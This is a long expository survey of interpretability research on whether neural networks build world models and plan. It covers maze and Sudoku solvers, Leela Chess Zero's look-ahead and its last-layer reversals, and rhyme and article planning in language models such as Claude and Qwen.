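Linear probes could read many facts from both the high-level and low-level states. In Sudoku, they identified whether a digit broke a rule in its row, column or box with about 88 per cent accuracy. In mazes, they identified whether the model's current route was valid with 95.7 per cent accuracy from the high-level state and 92.1 per cent from the low-level state. However, about 93 per cent of the final routes were valid, so a probe that always output "valid" would do about as well.

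To test whether HRM used these facts, Rodrigues and Kang removed the direction that each probe had learned:

```
new state = state - (state . w) x w

state = (3, 4),  w = (1, 0)   gives   new state = (0, 4)
```

Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The removal erases the part along w and leaves the rest. In both mazes and Sudoku, it had little effect on the answers, about the same as removing random directions.

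One explanation is that HRM stores these facts without using them. For example, the model may not need to represent whether a route is valid in order to find it, since validity is a fact about the finished answer. Another is that HRM stores the same fact in several ways. Each position has 512 numbers, and if two carry the same information, erasing one leaves the other. The result is a good reason not to treat a probe's direction as part of the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the information is unused.

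The result also depends on the network and on the kind of change. In Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent, adding a probe's direction made the agent take a chosen route far more often than adding random numbers did. Removing information is often a weaker test than adding it, as the experiments with Terry also suggest.

Larger changes to HRM had much larger effects. Rodrigues and Kang took the low-level state from one maze and put it into a run on another. When they did this at step 4 or later, the share of valid routes fell from 92 per cent to between 36 and 49 per cent. Swapping the high-level state had little effect until the last step, when it lowered the share by 26 percentage points.

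They conclude that the low-level state carries the unfinished route. This is plausible, but a low-level state from another maze also contains information about that maze's walls, which could do the same damage. Checking whether the new answers resembled the other maze's route would help distinguish the two explanations. In Sudoku, Rodrigues and Kang did find that a high-level state from another puzzle pulled the answer toward that puzzle.

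Setting the low-level state to zero for one step never reduced performance by more than 4.5 points. HRM can apparently rebuild an empty state from the high-level state and the maze, but it often fails to correct a misleading one. By contrast, the best networks of Bansal and colleagues nearly always recovered when a misleading state was swapped in.

Rodrigues and Kang also used sparse autoencoders to look for a small set of important features. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of valid maze routes by 3.0 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 50 random features. They infer that the computation is spread widely across the hidden state. The result could also mean that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its importance.

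### Refining an answer or guessing again

Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as refining a solution from step to step. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* gives a different account, based on extremely hard Sudoku puzzles. On average, HRM's error falls smoothly over the segments. On a single puzzle, the error usually drops quickly at first, stays flat for many segments and then either falls suddenly to zero or never does. An average can hide such jumps:

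```
wrong cells after segment    1    2    3    4
puzzle A                    20    0    0    0
puzzle B                    20   20    0    0
puzzle C                    20   20   20    0
average                     20   13    7    0
```

A sudden solution isn't enough to show that HRM is guessing, because a program that searches by trying digits and backing up after a contradiction could also show no progress for a long time and then finish at once. Better evidence comes from some of the puzzles HRM fails, where its hidden state settles at a fixed point whose answer is wrong. The researchers interpret these points as answers with fewer rule conflicts than similar answers, so that small changes add conflicts. A search that kept track of alternatives would abandon such an answer, but HRM tends to stay at the first fixed point it reaches.

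HRM also has trouble keeping correct answers. On puzzles with just one row or one cell missing, it held a stable solution only about 75 per cent of the time, and sometimes it never filled in a single missing cell correctly. Adding easier versions of the puzzles to the training data fixed this and raised accuracy on the hard ones from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent. Combining this with altered inputs and several versions of the trained model raised accuracy to 96.9 per cent. These additions gave HRM more attempts, so it tried many of the alternatives across separate runs rather than within a single one.

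It is unclear how far this account applies to mazes, where HRM usually finds its route by the second segment. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, provide some evidence about how information moves there. They added noise to the hidden state at one cell and measured how much of the resulting change stayed within one step of that cell along the maze's path. In HRM's high-level state, 37 per cent of the change did, compared with 2.6 per cent expected by chance.

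Within a cycle, a change to the high-level state mostly affects nearby cells, and its influence spreads farther over later cycles, so the state doesn't simply hold a global plan. The contrast was sharper in the Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller relative of HRM, where 58 per cent of the change stayed nearby within a cycle and only 4 per cent did across cycles. Local changes that gradually spread would fit flood fill or dead-end filling, but also a process that smooths out inconsistencies between neighbouring cells. The noise test doesn't distinguish between them because it measures how far an effect travels, not what information it carries.

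### Whether competence requires a model

All these studies looked for a model inside a particular network. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked whether any sufficiently capable agent must have one. They considered an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 - d) times the best possible chance.

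Suppose that an action leads from one state to another with probability P. Richens and colleagues proved that for n greater than 1, anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can estimate P with an error of at most

```
sqrt( 2 x P x (1 - P) / ((n - 1) x (1 - d)) )
```

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability each time the agent pushes it. The agent can succeed by getting the door to open at most 12 times in 20 tries, or by getting it to open more than 12 times, and its first move commits it to one option. Repeating the offer with other numbers shows where the agent's preference switches, which gives an estimate of the probability. If P is 0.5 and d is 0.1, the error in this estimate is at most 0.11 for n = 51 and 0.03 for n = 501.

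The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at reaching goals in one move even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states. The method recovered the probabilities with low average error, even though the agent failed completely on some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions.

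*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. It also proves that the result holds for less general agents, since the method needs only goals that combine two different subgoals.

However, a network can do one task very well without this kind of general competence. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a new start and destination, the model trained on shortest routes wrote the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

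Earlier studies often tested for a world model by checking whether the network's next move was legal. Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show why this test is weak. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and a move is legal unless its column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions.

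They therefore added two tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different situations and a continuation is legal after only one of them, the model should allow it only after that route.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location decoded | Same situation treated alike | Differences found |
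|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last column probably underrates the first two models, which could reasonably give legal but wasteful turns a low probability. The column before it avoids this problem because it compares each model's continuations with one another. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted each model's routes, and even the random-walk model's map included streets in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets.

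These faults made the shortest-route model bad at handling detours. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. The training journeys averaged about 40 items, so roughly a third of trips would have met at least one detour, and most of those trips must have failed. The random-walk model coped better with detours, as its better scores would suggest.

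The two studies are compatible. An agent that gets lost after one wrong turn is not competent from every state, so Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't imply that it has an accurate map. Vafa and colleagues' results also show that a successful probe doesn't guarantee a coherent map, since a probe could identify the model's current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time although the model's overall map was incoherent.

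Another test is to change the format of a maze, because a solver with a reliable map should not depend much on how the maze is presented. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86 per cent of five-by-five mazes given as lists of connections but only 34 per cent given as grids of characters. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a light model from 2025, and newer models have long overtaken it. The gap is also ambiguous, because a model may fail to read the grid and so never build a map.

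### Having a model without searching it

Richens and colleagues are explicit that their theorem concerns what an agent's choices encode, not whether the agent plans with it. A lookup table makes the difference clear. Here is one for three rooms in a row, A, B and C:

```
              goal A    goal B    goal C
in room A     stay      right     right
in room B     left      stay      right
in room C     left      left      stay
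```

An agent that follows this table always takes the shortest route. Anyone who knows that moving left undoes moving right can use the table to work out the layout of the rooms. The table therefore encodes an accurate map, but the agent only looks up one entry at a time and never considers where a move leads. Even if a search program filled in the table beforehand, the agent does not search when it acts.

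A table like this works for only one layout. The maze transformers, the mouse network and HRM all solve mazes they did not see in training, so they must work out much of each route from the new maze. Pure memory is therefore an unlikely explanation. But solving new mazes doesn't imply search, because dead-end filling and the backward climb of Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer can solve new problems without comparing routes.

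## Look-ahead in a chess network

No lookup table could cover all the positions that arise in chess, and no short procedure like dead-end filling solves them. People and conventional programs choose moves partly by working out what may follow. A network that plays well in a single forward pass might do something similar, or it might rely on a very large stock of patterns. Jenner and colleagues looked for evidence of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, which its developers trained to play well rather than to illustrate an algorithm.

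### The network and its training target

The full engine combines a network with a tree search. Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy network, which picks a move in one forward pass. A Lichess bot running a slightly smaller version of this network without search reached ratings above 2600, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a language model treats a word, so the hidden state holds a list of 768 numbers for every square. Each layer has 24 attention heads, each with 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares.

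The network's value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A separate output scores each legal move using only the last layer's numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

The training target for the policy comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and counts how often it tries each move. At every position in the search, it follows the move with the highest score:

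```
score = value + c x prior x sqrt(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)
```

The value is the average result found below the move so far, from -1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The prior is the probability that the policy network gave the move, and c sets how much the prior matters. Suppose that c is 2 and the search has made 100 visits:

```
              prior   value   visits   score
quiet move    0.60    0.10      95     0.10 + 0.125 = 0.23
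sacrifice     0.05    0.80       5     0.80 + 0.167 = 0.97
```

The next visit goes to the sacrifice, although the policy network gave it a low probability. When the search ends, each move's share of the visits becomes the policy network's training target. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network.

Training Leela on visit shares counts as outcome-only, as does training on Stockfish's values, which Ruoss and colleagues used. But the visit shares summarise hundreds of later positions, so training directly rewards the network for predicting the result of looking ahead. Look-ahead in Leela is therefore less surprising than in the Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues, which learned only from the game's rewards, and it is weaker evidence that networks develop look-ahead without help from a search program.

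### Choosing puzzles that need look-ahead

In one of the puzzles, White can win only by giving up a knight:

```
move 1   White   knight to g6
move 2   Black   pawn takes the knight on g6   (the only reply)
move 3   White   rook from d4 to h4, checkmate
```

The researchers count each player's turn as one move. The knight's move loses a piece for nothing unless White follows it with the rook's move, so a player who looks ahead has a reason to choose it. But a network could also choose it because it has learned that similar knight moves tend to work.

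To make such shortcuts less likely, Jenner and colleagues filtered 900,000 Lichess puzzles using a much weaker network with only 390,000 weights. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10 per cent probability to any of the winning side's moves, or if Leela gave less than 50 per cent to any of them. They also required the weak network to give at least 50 per cent to the opponent's reply, so that there was one clear continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, remained.

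This selection limits what the results can show about Leela's play in general. It also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original ones. The evidence for look-ahead was weaker in the selected puzzles where the reply landed on a different square.

### Finding the third move inside the network

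The researchers used activation patching, which requires a second, slightly different position for each puzzle. They generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept only candidates that cut Leela's probability for the winning move below 10 per cent but hardly affected the weak network's probability for it. From these, they chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least overall.

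In the knight puzzle, the altered square was h6. The pawn's capture on g6 probably opens the h-file for the rook, so a change on h6 could spoil the checkmate without making the knight's move look worse.

Jenner and colleagues then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the numbers at one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. They measured the fall in the log odds of the winning move, where log odds are the logarithm of p / (1 - p) for a probability p. The average results for layer 10 were:

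| Square replaced | Fall in log odds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Where the third move lands | 1.88 | 50% falls to 13% |
| The most important other square | 0.55 | 50% falls to 37% |

The second row leaves out the altered square and the square where the first move lands, because both would matter whatever method the network used. It averages the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle, which makes the comparison demanding. In the knight puzzle, the most important square was h6 in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers and g6 near the end. The information seems to pass from the altered square to the square of the future checkmate, then to the square of the move Leela has to choose.

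One attention head, head 12 in layer 12, often copies information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. The researchers set the single attention weight connecting these two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. But in most puzzles the single weight made less difference, so information must also travel by other paths.

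Other heads follow the way the pieces move, such as those that attend mainly to squares a knight's move away. If Leela uses these heads to work out what a piece will do after the third move, blocking them at that piece's future square should lower the odds it gives the winning move. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, blocking them reduced the log odds of the winning move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece had little effect.

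Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a simple probe to predict the third move from the network's hidden state. Given the landing square of the first move, the probe identified the landing square of the third with 92 per cent accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not working out the square entirely by itself. However, a trained network that merely recognised familiar mating patterns might also represent the square where the mate will happen.

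In an interview about the work on an AI safety podcast (Filan, 2024, *38.3*), Jenner said that the probe alone would have left the mechanism unclear. Subtracting the probe's direction from the hidden state often damaged Leela's play, but so did random changes. Bush and colleagues changed their Sokoban agent's moves by adding a direction, but Jenner's team had no experiment in which this made Leela choose a different move. The causal evidence comes from patching and from intervening on the attention heads, and in some puzzles those interventions had no effect.

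### More distant moves and other lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the same player's third and fourth. Probes could also predict the landing squares of these moves, but accuracy fell as the moves became more distant. For the seventh move, accuracy was low but still higher than on a random network.

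The effects depended heavily on the kind of position. Changing the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect in puzzles where the opponent captures on the third move's square and the fifth move lands elsewhere. It had almost no effect in puzzles where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the sequence ended in checkmate, while a different head in the same layer was more active in other positions.

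These results are hard to reconcile with a general search procedure that treats every position alike. They also don't suggest that the network memorised a separate pattern for every tactic, because the same head seems to respond to the same arrangement of landing squares whether it occurs at moves one to three or three to five. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't show whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

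Cruz also tested whether Leela considers more than one line, using 609 puzzles with two good continuations. Leela gave the first move of each continuation a probability of about one half. Disturbing the square where one line's third move would land often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. Its choice therefore depends on later moves in both lines.

This could count as a minimal form of search. However, the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so anything that weakens one line makes the other more likely. Leela could be looking ahead along each line separately and comparing them only through the final scores. Two competing pattern detectors would also produce the same result.

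An informal test that Jenner described to Filan is more suggestive. In a few positions with two ways to start a mating attack, the researchers blocked one of the two moves inside the network, and the value head still predicted a win. Blocking both lowered the prediction by more than the sum of the separate effects, as one would expect if the network took the better of two options. The team never turned this into a proper experiment because suitable positions were hard to find automatically.

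In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the computation of a newer version of Leela into many small features. For each of the network's two most probable moves, they listed the 100 features that most influenced the move's probability. On average, only 7 per cent of the features on the two lists combined appeared on both. They describe this as parallel reasoning about the candidate moves. But the network's final stage scores each move from the squares where it starts and ends, so the two lists would probably differ a good deal even if the network never looked ahead.

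### The case against learned search

In the LessWrong post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, p.b. (2024) argued that Leela could have learned patterns that span several moves. Such a pattern might include a rook needing to reach h4 later, which would make h4 important inside the network without any calculation. Unusual positions would help distinguish these patterns from a search algorithm, because the algorithm would work on any position and the patterns only on those they cover.

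For the test, p.b. collected 193,704 chess problems composed as puzzles rather than taken from real games. p.b. then removed problems that were faulty, used invented rules or had several winning moves, which left 1,895. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of these.

The results suggest that Leela did not solve these problems by calculating the mate. Calculation should have made longer mates harder, but Leela did better on them than on shorter ones. The value head should also have predicted a win, but when Leela chose the right move, the predicted chance of White winning was about 40 per cent, however long the mate was. When Leela chose a wrong move, the figure was about 30 per cent. Even among the problems Leela solved, the predicted chance fell to zero when White had far fewer pieces.

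Jenner replied that many of these problems were probably too hard for Leela, and that it got the first move right largely by luck, because the move looked natural. For this reason, his team had discarded puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. p.b. had considered the same filter but thought it would invite the opposite complaint, that the test singled out problems on which such networks do badly.

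The disagreement was narrower than the post's title suggests. The post describes its results as consistent with a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead, but rules out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's strength. Jenner found it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part, and expected most of the network's weights to store knowledge and patterns. He objected mainly to "ruling out" anything based on such hard problems.

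They were also testing different claims. p.b. deliberately used the word "search", meaning a process that goes through possible outcomes. Jenner and colleagues had claimed only look-ahead along a single line, which is not search. The composed problems are reasonable evidence against a search that works reliably in any position, but weak evidence against look-ahead that helps only in some positions.

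### Solutions that appear and then disappear

Jenner and colleagues selected only puzzles that Leela solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles on which the same network reaches the right move partway through its layers but then plays a different one.

Researchers read Leela's preferred move at each layer with the logit lens, which sends that layer's unfinished hidden state straight to the output stage. Every layer in Leela also rescales the hidden state, so they kept the later layers' rescaling but zeroed out everything those layers would add. This gives a complete set of move probabilities for each layer.

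To check that these early readings meant something, they had the layers play a tournament against one another. Counting from layer 0, the ratings were:

| Layer | 0 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Playing strength hardly changes in the middle of the network, then rises steeply from layer 12, where the attention head found by Jenner and colleagues carries information back from the third move. The rise is consistent with a contribution from look-ahead, but the many other heads in the same layers could also explain it.

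In one puzzle, Black can force mate by giving up the queen on b1. White has to recapture, and a rook then mates on a1. The probabilities of this move and of a quiet pawn move were:

| Move | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on b1 | 33.2% | 41.8% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| Pawn to b5 | 25.5% | 33.6% | 8.9% | 36.1% |

Before the last layer, the network ranks a forced mate above a losing pawn move. The last layer puts the pawn move ahead by a tenth of a percentage point, so the network plays it.

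Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. To exclude puzzles that the middle layers had solved by luck, they kept only those in which the full network found every later move once the earlier ones had been played. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the puzzles, and in 68 per cent the network replaced the solution with a quiet move.

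They then repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles, and by these measures the network was still looking ahead. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important in the middle layers. Zeroing the single attention weight lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of cases, as before. Probes read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles.

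Whether look-ahead produced the solution each time is less certain. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. When they zeroed the attention weight, the right move lost first place in 30 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 10 per cent when they zeroed all the head's other weights instead. Zeroing the matching weight in a second head as well raised the 30 per cent to 44. The 30 and 44 per cent figures are lower bounds on how often the solution depended on look-ahead, because information can take other routes, but in many of the remaining puzzles patterns may have been enough to find the move.

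### A preference for safe play

The quiet replacements suggested that late layers favour safety. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used formulas from an older version of the chess program Stockfish that score features of a position, such as the safety of the king. For each layer, they calculated how much a feature would change on average if the network drew its move from that layer's probabilities:

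```
preference = sum over legal moves of (probability x change in the feature)
```

Early and middle layers favoured attacks on the opponent's king, while later layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then steered the network by shifting the hidden state after layer 13 in the direction that made it give less weight to the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose the setting.

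This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but the percentage does not measure how many solutions that preference had suppressed. Puzzles tend to reward aggression, so steering toward aggressive moves should help even where the network had never found the answer. Indeed, the steering also solved 34 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. However, the researchers could not fully explain the effect by a simple preference for captures, checks or sacrifices, and steering by the same amount in random directions did much less.

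Steering at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In these puzzles, the probability of the right move stayed close to its value without steering through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer. The steering seems to have worked mainly by weakening the final layer's reversal, not by helping the network find a better solution.

Leela's training target favours the right moves in the forgotten puzzles over these quiet ones. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on those puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93 per cent of the visits. The probabilities just before the last layer were closer to this target than the final probabilities were in 78 per cent of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7 per cent of solved ones. The last layer therefore improves the policy on most positions and worsens it on a minority. Training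 on ordinary games could easily produce this, since safe moves are usually better in those games and positions like these are rare.

The value head also underestimated the winning side's chances. On forgotten puzzles, it gave that side a 22 per cent chance of winning before the solution was played and 76 per cent afterwards. In the queen sacrifice, the figures were 8 and 99 per cent. A search that carried the result of the best line back to the starting position would give similar values before and after the best move. In these puzzles, the results of any look-ahead don't reliably reach the network's overall evaluation.

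On the puzzles the network solved, the chance of winning before the move was already 63 per cent. This is higher than the 40 per cent p.b. found on composed problems, which somewhat supports Jenner's view that those problems were unusually hard for Leela. The two collections also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

### From the mechanism to the move

Jenner and colleagues showed that information about future moves influences Leela's choice of move. Their experiments give much the same results on the forgotten puzzles, where Leela does not play the move its look-ahead supports. The experiments can therefore show that a mechanism has some influence on the output, but not that its influence is decisive.

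Predicting the move also requires knowing what else affects the output and how strongly. Sandmann and colleagues located much of the reversal in the last feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each square separately, because the network still solved 63 per cent of the forgotten puzzles just before that block. They did not work out how the block represents safety. The newer Leela network that Lin and colleagues studied has a similar weakness. In one position it assigned a probability of only 29 per cent to a checkmate in one move, which rose to 91 per cent after they suppressed the feature that registered one of White's pawns near the king. Lin and colleagues traced the error to the network putting too much weight on defence.

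A wrong move, or a low estimate of the chance of winning, is not good evidence that the network lacks look-ahead either, which weakens the argument from composed problems. Judging Leela only by its chosen moves would also underestimate how well it can play after a small change. With a search of eight positions added, the engine played the right move in 54 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers took the move probabilities from before the last layer instead, that rose to 75 per cent.

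## Planning ahead in language models

Leela's training directly rewarded looking ahead, but training a language model to predict the next word does not. If language models plan anyway, planning can develop without a training target that directly rewards it.

Rhyming verse is a convenient place to look for planning. The second line of a couplet has to make sense and also end in a particular sound. A writer who improvises each word may reach the end and find that no rhyming word fits, so it helps to plan by picking the last word first and building the line towards it. Next-word training could reward this planning indirectly. Poets often choose the earlier words with the rhyme in mind, so a good guess at the rhyme helps to predict those words too.

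Standard training may also give language models little reason to plan, because it always shows them the correct earlier words, as on the star-shaped graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) suggests that this reduces the pressure to plan, since even if the model fails to prepare for a later word, the training text already includes the words that lead up to it. The paper also suggests that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure, because the model then has to continue from its own bad choices.

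### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, combining signals for sound and meaning just before the last word.

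The researchers traced the computation with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It approximates part of the network with 30 million features. The trace led back to the line break after "grab it", which the model processes as a separate position in the text. At that position, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model wrote any of the second line.

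The researchers then changed these features in the real model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and the words before it changed to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed both words and injected "green" at each position in turn, which changed the last word only at the line break.

In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature, and the line ended in the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line no longer rhymed, but it still led sensibly to the injected word. This is the best evidence that the planned word shapes the words before it. One of the published successes ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal more than the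 word.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. Either the transcoder missed some of these features, or the model doesn't always plan.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a newer Anthropic study, repeated the experiment on a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in words and another to turn the description back into a hidden state. At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. These descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, so the researchers tested this one by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions back into hidden states and added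 the difference between them at the line break.

With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd. In the main example, the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", which starts with the same five words as the original. So the edit is good evidence that the line break influences the last word of the line, but weaker evidence that it influences the words in between.

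### Forward and backward planning

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) define **forward planning** as forming, at an earlier position, an internal representation of a later word or of a property such as its rhyme. **Backward planning** is using that representation to choose the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen make the same distinction but require causal evidence for both. The representation must cause the model to write the later word and to write a context that suits that word.

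When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning. Backward planning would mean that the representation of Austin also influences the words leading up to it, which is unlikely here because "is" would probably follow "Texas" whatever the capital was. Decoding a future word is even weaker evidence of planning, because a probe could predict the next several outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which requires no planning.

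Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, had already turned the idea into a test with two parts:

- **Future-token encoding.** A feature that is active early on promotes a word the model will write later.
- **Precursor influence.** Subtracting that feature early on changes the next word, changes at least one word between it and the later one, and removes the later word from the output.

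If a feature promotes the later word but matters only right before the model writes it, they call this improvisation. They leave a case undecided if the later word already appears in the prompt or the subtraction produces nonsense.

Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features passed both parts of the test. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word, so this model seems to have improvised.

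The test found planning in 13 of 60 short programming tasks that the same model could solve, found improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive in the other 36. In one of the 13, the program had to sort pairs by their second item, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead and left the rule out.

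This is a plausible case of planning, but the second part of the test is fairly easy to pass. Each word depends on those before it, so any change to the next word can alter the rest of the text and remove the later word as a side effect. The test doesn't check whether the words in between make the later word more likely. In another of the 13 cases, the supposed plan for a "2" in a formula is a feature in the network's first layer, at the word "find" in the prompt, about 160 positions earlier. A first-layer feature probably reflects little beyond that word and its context, so calling it a plan for the formula is hard to justify.

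### Preparing for the very next word

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simpler case, because it depends on a word the model has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on incomplete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an", because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

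The smaller models often identified the later word but did not choose earlier words to fit it. In a similar task about counting dogs, they could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". When the researchers set the "accountant" features to zero, "an" became less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying the equivalent features by five made "an" much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The effect mostly vanished when they froze all the other features, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly.

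Maar and colleagues found a related effect in all 23 models they tested. When they steered a model at the question mark towards a different answer, for example from "eye" to "heart", the article before the answer tended to change too, in this case from "an" to "a". Small models can therefore match the article to the planned word when steering strengthens that word, even if they often fail to do so without steering.

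### Where open models keep the rhyme

A rhyme usually lies several words ahead, so it is a harder test. Maar and colleagues studied models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they used the average hidden state at one position in 85 first lines for each rhyme:

```
steering = 1.5 x (average for lines ending in "-ain"
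                  - average for lines ending in "-ick")
```

They added this either at the last word of the first line or at the line break after it. At the last word, it changed the rhyme in every model, and most models then produced the new rhyme about as reliably as they normally rhyme. At the line break, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. (The number in such names is the number of parameters in billions.)

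The test for backward planning was to give the model a second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", without its last word or the line before it, and have the model finish it. If the model had chosen the earlier words to lead to "-ick", it should still produce that rhyme more often than chance. All the models did, and lines written under steering toward a different rhyme led to that rhyme at similar rates.

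Hanna and Ameisen came to a different conclusion about Qwen-3. In the larger models, they found forward planning, in which features near the end of the second line make the model attend back to the end of the first, where it picks up the rhyme. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final word. After this change, the 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent.

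The words in between also changed, but the changes didn't help the model reach the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model complete each while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line. They found some features that prepare for a short phrase, such as "in the night", but these appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

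Ma and Rui looked for the exact position that controls the rhyme, in 14 models from three families. They replaced the hidden state at one position with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme, such as one ending in "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when they did this at every layer at once:

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
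|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
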